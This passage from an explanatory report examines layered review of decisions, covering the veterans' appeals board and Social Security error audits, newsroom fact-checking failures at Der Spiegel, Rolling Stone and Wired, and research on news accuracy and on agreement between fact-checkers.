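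The reviews may also have prevented mistakes that never reach the court. Between 2020 and 2022, the most common error reviewers found in cases under the newer procedure was sending a case back to the regional office without good reason (31% of the total). Correcting such an error can save a veteran months of waiting, but it would hardly affect the number of appeals. The Board could not say how often judges corrected such errors, because until 2024 it did not record whether they fixed the errors identified in the memoranda. It knew only that judges formally disputed about one finding a month.

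### Finding the same mistake in many cases

The Social Security Administration, which also decides disability claims, uses its data to look for recurring mistakes. Curda describes its method, drawing partly on a 2021 report that Ho, Marcus and Gerald Ray wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure. Social Security made "heat maps" showing how common each type of error was among its judges. A judge who kept making a mistake that others avoided got direct feedback. If many judges made the same mistake, the cause was probably a confusing rule or poor training.

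Since 2011 Social Security's judges have also had an online tool, "How MI Doing?", that shows how often the agency's reviewers agree with their decisions and how that compares with the rates for their office, their region and the country. It also shows why their earlier decisions were sent back and links to training on each problem.

This makes better use of a reviewer's time, because one finding can improve hundreds of later decisions. It also depends less on catching a particular draft before the agency issues it. But a judge's agreement rate is still based on reversals, so a judge could raise it by learning what reviewers like. None of this work on Social Security includes a test like the one at the Board, so it is unclear how much the tools improved decisions.

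*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), the recommendation that the Administrative Conference adopted after receiving the report, compares ways of choosing cases to review. Random selection can waste reviewers' time on cases that are unlikely to contain problems. An agency can instead select more of the kinds of cases that have caused problems before, such as those involving a particular illness or legal issue, but its reviewers may then miss new kinds of mistakes. The Conference suggests combining several methods. It also advises agencies with large caseloads to consider AI tools that help reviewers find possible errors, as long as people still make the judgments.

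The Board used one random sample both to measure its accuracy and to correct errors. A random sample is right for measurement, because a sample of suspicious cases would exaggerate the error rate, but suspicious cases are better for correction. If 10% of all drafts contain an error but 30% of drafts on some complicated subject do, reviewers who choose that subject will read three times as many faulty drafts in the same time. The break-even ratio also falls, from 9 to about 2.3. An agency could assign a separate group of reviewers to each task, so that the errors found by those who correct drafts don't lower the reported accuracy rate.

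The Conference also warns agencies not to judge quality by appeal outcomes alone, since appealed cases may not be typical, and urges them to test periodically whether their review systems work.

### Changes since 2023

GAO found in November 2023 that the Board had not fully analysed why its judges made their most common errors or why the court sent so many cases back. The Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate, and one official did the calculation without anyone checking it. The Board had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020, so GAO couldn't verify the rates for those years.

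GAO made four recommendations. The Board accepted three, at least in principle: to write down and check the calculation, to track whether judges correct the errors that reviewers find, and to study the causes of errors and remands. It rejected the fourth, to study how consistent its judges are with one another, arguing that enforcing consistency would threaten their independence. GAO replied that it wanted the Board to measure differences, not to force judges to agree, and that a large difference might show that a judge had misunderstood the law.

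The Board has made some changes, according to the progress notes that accompany GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Since January 2024 more than one official has worked on the accuracy calculation, and the Board's budget office reviews it. By June 2024 judges had to state in writing whether they accepted each finding and were correcting the error. The Board has also consulted Social Security about its heat maps. GAO says the Board was developing a monthly report to show judges which of their decisions the court had sent back. In October 2024 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open.

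There is little sign so far that these changes have affected outcomes in court. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by Stolz's firm, CCK Law, says the court still sends back about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews.

The Board could repeat Ho and colleagues' comparison, but it would need more than a year of data. In 2023 it was sampling about 300 drafts a month, or 3,600 a year. With an appeal rate of 8%, the standard error for one year's sample would be nearly half a percentage point, too large to detect the effect the reviews could plausibly have. A quicker test would be to send the new monthly reports to a random half of the Board's judges and see whether the court sends back fewer of those judges' later decisions.

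## Fact-checking chains in newsrooms

Before a magazine prints a long investigation, at least four people may review the reporter's work. An editor reads the drafts and asks for more reporting where the evidence is thin. A fact-checker checks the text line by line, a lawyer looks for passages that could lead to a lawsuit, and a senior editor decides whether to publish. Most newspapers and broadcasters have no separate fact-checkers and rely on reporters and their editors to get the facts right.

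Unlike appeal judges, fact-checkers can gather new evidence by phoning the people in a story. But they often have little authority. American magazines typically give the job to younger reporters or college graduates, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone’s investigation* (2015), and these checkers may have to challenge much more senior colleagues.

### Two ways to check a fact

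Fact-checkers can compare a story with the reporter's notes, recordings and documents. This catches slips such as a misspelt name or a wrong date, but not errors that were already in the notes. They can also phone the people quoted, and will usually find out if the reporter misquoted them or made them up. If a source lied to the reporter, however, the checker may hear the same lie again and would need evidence from someone else to expose it.

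Checkers correct many small mistakes. Zach Helfand of *The New Yorker* admits in *Vaunted* (2025) that he turned in the article with 79 errors, all of which his checker fixed. Checkers at the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* made 1,153 corrections to a single issue, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*.

*Der Spiegel* has one of the largest checking departments in the world. In 2019 the department had about 80 staff, of whom about 50 checked articles, mostly in their own fields of expertise. But if a reporter was the only witness to a scene, the checker largely had to take the reporter's word for it.

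### The invented stories in *Der Spiegel*

In December 2018 *Der Spiegel* revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its star reporters, had invented people, scenes and quotations for years. He had written or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website, and had won about 40 journalism prizes. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019) is the final report of the three journalists the magazine appointed to investigate. Two of them held senior posts there, and one had briefly helped look into the accusations before Relotius confessed. The report is nevertheless very critical of the magazine's editors. Relotius declined to speak to the investigators.

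Relotius worked for a section that specialised in reportage, long narrative articles built around scenes the reporter has witnessed. The section heads, who admired him, were the first to read his drafts, and they judged such articles mainly as writing. Ullrich Fichtner, the editor who had discovered Relotius, wrote that an editor's first reaction to stories like these is "to be pleased, not suspicious" (quoted in English by Columbia Journalism Review). The section heads could have asked for photographs, recordings or the phone numbers of his main characters.

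The fact-checker came next. He and a half-time assistant checked everything the section published, wherever in the world it was set. He seldom consulted the magazine's specialists, and colleagues noticed that he marked unusually few corrections on manuscripts. The magazine's rules also required less checking for descriptions of places and social settings in reportage than for news. Relotius took advantage of this by directing the checker to trivial points and saying that the local police had given him other details.

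After the scandal broke, staff rechecked all of Relotius's articles and found many plain factual errors that the checker had missed. The heads of the checking department concluded that very careful work could have exposed the fraud, but only if the checker had already been sceptical of Relotius. Lucas Graves, a journalism researcher at Oxford, told reporters that checks like these aren't designed to catch deliberate fabrication (Bangor Daily News (2018)). Both points are probably right. A checker who finds five small mistakes normally just corrects them. To suspect fraud, the checker would have to wonder why a reporter who claims to have been at the scene got so much wrong.

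To make fraud riskier, the commission proposed that the magazine pick one page of each issue at random. Checkers would then ask whoever wrote the article on that page for notes, recordings and the contact details of everyone in it. Suppose an issue contains 50 articles and each is equally likely to be picked. A reporter who wrote 60 articles would have a 70% chance of facing at least one check. The chance would be higher for someone who wrote long articles, because they take up more pages.

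The commission also suggested leaving one random article a week unchecked, so that every author would have to work as if nobody would check their article. Some people at the magazine suspected that the checkers made writers lazy, and several checkers told the commission about colleagues who relied on them to rescue badly researched stories. If that is common, the checkers' presence encourages some of the errors they correct.

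### Three warnings about Relotius

The checks before publication missed the fraud, but the commission found three clear warnings that could have stopped Relotius. The first came in November 2015, when a reader used a simple Google search to check an article about a British woman whose vase turned out to be a First World War shell. He emailed a calm, detailed list of errors, and the editor-in-chief's office forwarded it to the editor-in-chief and to Matthias Geyer, the head of Relotius's section. Nobody replied to the reader or asked the checkers to look into it. Geyer told the commission he couldn't remember the email.

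In April 2017 a crew from the magazine's television company found a boy in Iraq whom Relotius had described as one of two brothers sent on suicide missions. The boys were apparently not brothers, and this boy was in a different prison from the one in the article. A senior member of the television team is sure he mentioned the discrepancies to someone running Relotius's section, but the section's heads say they never heard about them. Relotius came to the editing room and explained the problems away. The crew did not pursue the discrepancies, partly because they assumed the magazine's checkers had verified the article.

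The third warning came from Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter who had worked with Relotius on a story about migrants and an American border militia. In November 2018 Moreno noticed that a man Relotius called Jaeger had appeared in *The New York Times* under the name Chris Maloof. He sent his evidence to the checker in confidence. The checker replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

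Moreno told Geyer on 16 November that Relotius had fabricated his parts of the story, and emailed written evidence two days later. The commission thought the email was clear enough to act on. An editor could have contacted Maloof through his Instagram profile, or phoned the photographer who had taken his picture. Instead, the editors passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked for a response, which gave him the chance to forge more evidence. On 30 November the magazine published a cover story on climate change that included passages by Relotius from Kiribati, a Pacific island nation he had never visited.

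By then Moreno was in the United States, gathering evidence at his own expense. He filmed Maloof and another militia member saying they had never met Relotius. When editors confronted Relotius with the videos, he produced a doctored email that seemed to clear him, and Fichtner began to doubt the videos. Moreno had a friend send the magazine an absurd message from a nearly identical address to show how easy such emails were to fake. Relotius confessed on 13 December, almost four weeks after Moreno's phone call to Geyer.

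Fichtner says in his defence that he had only circumstantial evidence, felt like a judge and didn't want to make a mistake. Condemning an honest reporter would indeed have done great harm. But the editors could have made two phone calls or held back a few paragraphs about Kiribati without deciding whether Relotius was guilty. These steps would have done little harm if he had been innocent, so they required much less certainty than firing him.

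The commission concluded that the editors trusted Relotius and distrusted Moreno. Fehrle, a commission member, adds in *The Relotius Scandal* that people suspected Moreno of jealousy. She reports that three years later the magazine had adopted stricter rules for documenting research and set up an office to follow up tips from readers. These changes address both the failure to detect fraud and the failure to act on warnings, but Fehrle gives no figures on whether errors have become rarer.

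### Rolling Stone and its single source

In November 2014 *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. The magazine effectively withdrew her account 16 days later, and the police later found no substantive basis for it. *Rolling Stone* asked Columbia Journalism School to investigate. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz wrote the school's report and were paid only their expenses.

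The investigators found no sign that the reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had invented anything. But Erdely relied on Jackie for almost everything about the attack. She never spoke to the three friends who Jackie said had met her just afterwards. In Jackie's account, one friend urged her to get help, but the other two worried about what reporting a rape would do to their social lives. All three told the investigators that they would have talked to Erdely, and they denied saying what the article quoted. Erdely also never identified the lifeguard who had supposedly led the attack. She asked the fraternity to comment on an alleged gang rape but didn't provide the date or other details. The fraternity said later that its records showed no party that night and no members who worked as lifeguards.

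| Person | What they knew before publication | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Erdely, reporter | She hadn't reached the friends or identified the lifeguard | Looked for the friends herself and given the fraternity the details |
| Sean Woods, her editor | He knew about both gaps | Refused to publish until she filled them, or told readers about them |
| Fact-checker | She knew that nobody had interviewed the friends | Put the details to the fraternity, or asked her boss for support |
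| Coco McPherson, head of checking | She read the final draft, which relied heavily on one source | Questioned the editors about it |
| Will Dana, managing editor | He read drafts but didn't know that the lifeguard was unidentified | Asked how Erdely had confirmed the story |

A lawyer also reviewed the article, but the magazine would not disclose what she had asked.

The fact-checker rightly went back to the source, Jackie, and spent more than four hours on the phone with her. Jackie corrected details and described the scene vividly, and the checker came away without doubts. Jackie's answers made the magazine more confident in the story, but they weren't independent evidence.

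The checker did notice that a harsh quotation from one of the friends had come from Jackie, not from him. On the draft, she asked whether the article should attribute it to Jackie and whether anyone could confirm it with him. Woods and Erdely decided to leave the attribution unclear. Woods had also cut a line saying that Jackie refused to give the lifeguard's full name. The checker didn't take her concerns to McPherson, who later said that editors "above my pay grade" had decided not to contact the friends.

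Woods says he repeatedly asked Erdely to find the friends, while she says she wishes someone had pushed her harder. The magazine's records don't show who is right. Dana told the investigators he had trusted that fact-checking would resolve any gaps. The television crew at *Der Spiegel* made a similar assumption about the magazine's checkers. In both cases, people took less care because they believed someone else had checked.

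Hiring more checkers would probably not have helped *Rolling Stone* much, because its checker had found the most important gap. The correction rate of a layer of checking is the share of errors the checkers notice multiplied by the share of those that someone then fixes. If checkers notice 60% of serious errors and editors act on half of the warnings, the correction rate is 30%. Checkers who notice 80% would raise it to 40%. If editors instead acted on 90% of the original checkers' warnings, it would rise to 54%.

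The Columbia report recommends firm rules, such as always asking people to respond to the details of damaging claims about them. A junior checker would then only have to point out that a required step was missing, which is easier than arguing that a senior editor's judgment is wrong. The magazine's senior editors all thought their procedures needed no change. They blamed decisions made because of the sensitive subject, but the investigators found that Erdely had skipped steps that Jackie never objected to.

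PressThink (2015) criticises the report for paying too little attention to how Erdely chose the story. She had set out to find a single emblematic case, and Jackie's was the most dramatic she heard. An account that stands out is more likely than others to contain exaggeration or invention, so a magazine that looks for extraordinary stories needs better checks than one that prints ordinary ones. The same applies to *Der Spiegel*, whose editors told Relotius and Moreno in advance what sort of characters to find.

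### An invented feature in *Wired*

In May 2025 the technology magazine *Wired* published a feature about couples who married in the video game Minecraft. The article carried the byline of Margaux Blanchard, a freelancer new to the magazine. *Wired* later removed it and explained what had happened in *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025).

Editors became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the information they needed to pay her in the usual way. They ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably written by a human. The editors concluded that the story was made up only after they looked into the details. *Wired* acknowledged that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or the usual final edit by a senior editor.

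So the feature is no evidence that *Wired*'s full process would have missed the fraud. The detection tools examined only the prose, whereas a checker who tried to phone the people quoted would probably have discovered the problem within a day. AI has made it much easier to produce a plausible pitch and a polished draft. If more of the articles that reach editors are fabricated as a result, contacting the sources becomes more important, even for a short, harmless-looking feature.

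### Measuring the errors that remain

Inquiries into scandals don't show how often checking works, because a false story that a checker stops is never printed and doesn't lead to an inquiry. Magazines rarely publish lists of the stories they dropped, so it is also hard to know how often checkers remove true statements or editors abandon true stories.

To find out how many errors reach readers, researchers have mostly asked the people quoted in the news. Mitchell Charnley introduced the method in 1936, and found errors in 46% of American newspaper reports. In the largest such study, *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers to their sources. Nearly half of the articles contained at least one factual error, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, and 61% contained an error of some kind if subjective complaints also counted.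 (Some summaries, such as European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006), describe the 61% as factual errors.)

Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl later used the same method in Europe. Sources found factual errors in 60% of articles in Swiss regional newspapers and 52% in Italian ones, compared with 48% in the American study. Poynter (2012) notes that too few Italian sources replied to support general conclusions about Italy.

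The sources' opinion is a weak reference standard. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast asked reporters about the errors that sources had alleged, and the reporters disputed most of them. Many of these disputes were over matters of opinion, such as which part of a story deserved emphasis. Reporters have reasons to deny mistakes, but Tillinghast's results suggest that the higher figures in particular overstate the problem.

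These surveys would also miss the worst failures, because an invented source can't fill in a questionnaire and a source who misled the reporter has no reason to report an error. Jackie went through her story with the fact-checker for hours and would presumably have rated the article as accurate.

Published corrections are an even poorer measure. In Maier's research on corrections, sources identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 articles, and the newspapers corrected only 23 of those articles, or less than 2% (Slate). The number of corrections a newspaper prints therefore depends mostly on how willing it is to admit mistakes. If a newspaper printed twice as many corrections after dismissing its copy editors, who check language and facts just before publication, it could be making more errors or admitting a larger share of them. *The New York Times* abolished its separate copy desk in 2017,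 but nobody seems to have published a reliable comparison of its error rates before and after.

Research on science journalism has the same gap. For *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (2018), Brooke Borel and colleagues surveyed and interviewed journalists about how their publications check stories. Their report distinguishes a magazine model, in which a separate person checks the facts, from a newspaper model, in which reporters and editors do so, but it doesn't show which model leaves fewer errors.

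No controlled study appears to have estimated how much accuracy an extra layer of checking adds in a newsroom. Comparing magazines that have checkers with newspapers that lack them wouldn't provide an estimate, because they also differ in the kinds of stories they publish and how much time they have. The counts from *The New Yorker* and *Der Spiegel* show that checkers change a lot, but not how many errors they missed or how many of the changes mattered.

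The Relotius commission's proposal to leave one random article a week unchecked could fill the gap. After a year the magazine would have about 50 unchecked articles, which a separate team could compare with 50 that had been checked as usual. If half of the unchecked articles and a quarter of the checked ones contained a factual error, this test would probably reveal the difference. It would not show how well checking protects against fraud, because fraud is far too rare to show up in 100 articles.

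### When two fact-checking organisations judge the same claim

Organisations such as PolitiFact instead rate claims that politicians or others have already made in public, often on a scale from true to false. When two organisations rate the same claim, researchers can compare their ratings as they would compare two radiologists' readings of the same scan.

In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared 1,178 ratings by PolitiFact with 325 by *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found only 77 claims that both had rated. They gave 49 of these the same rating and another 22 a similar one. They agreed often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False".

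Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found closer agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that investigates rumours. Of 749 claims that both checked, only one received conflicting verdicts after the researchers adjusted for minor differences in the ratings. That adjustment explains part of the difference from Lim's study. If similar ratings count as agreement in her data too, the rate rises from 64% to 92%. Snopes also checks many viral rumours, such as fake photographs, which are often simply false.

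Middling ratings are harder to agree on partly because checkers can misjudge a claim in the middle of the scale in either direction, but a claim at the end in only one. "Half True" also covers several different problems, such as a politician quoting a correct figure without its context or combining a true statement with a false one. Two checkers can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much missing context matters, just as scientists who agreed that a criticism was correct often disagreed about its significance.

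Two organisations that agree may both be wrong, for example because they relied on the same faulty statistics. The claims that both check may also be unusually prominent or easy to assess, so the agreement rates may not apply to the many claims that only one of them checks.
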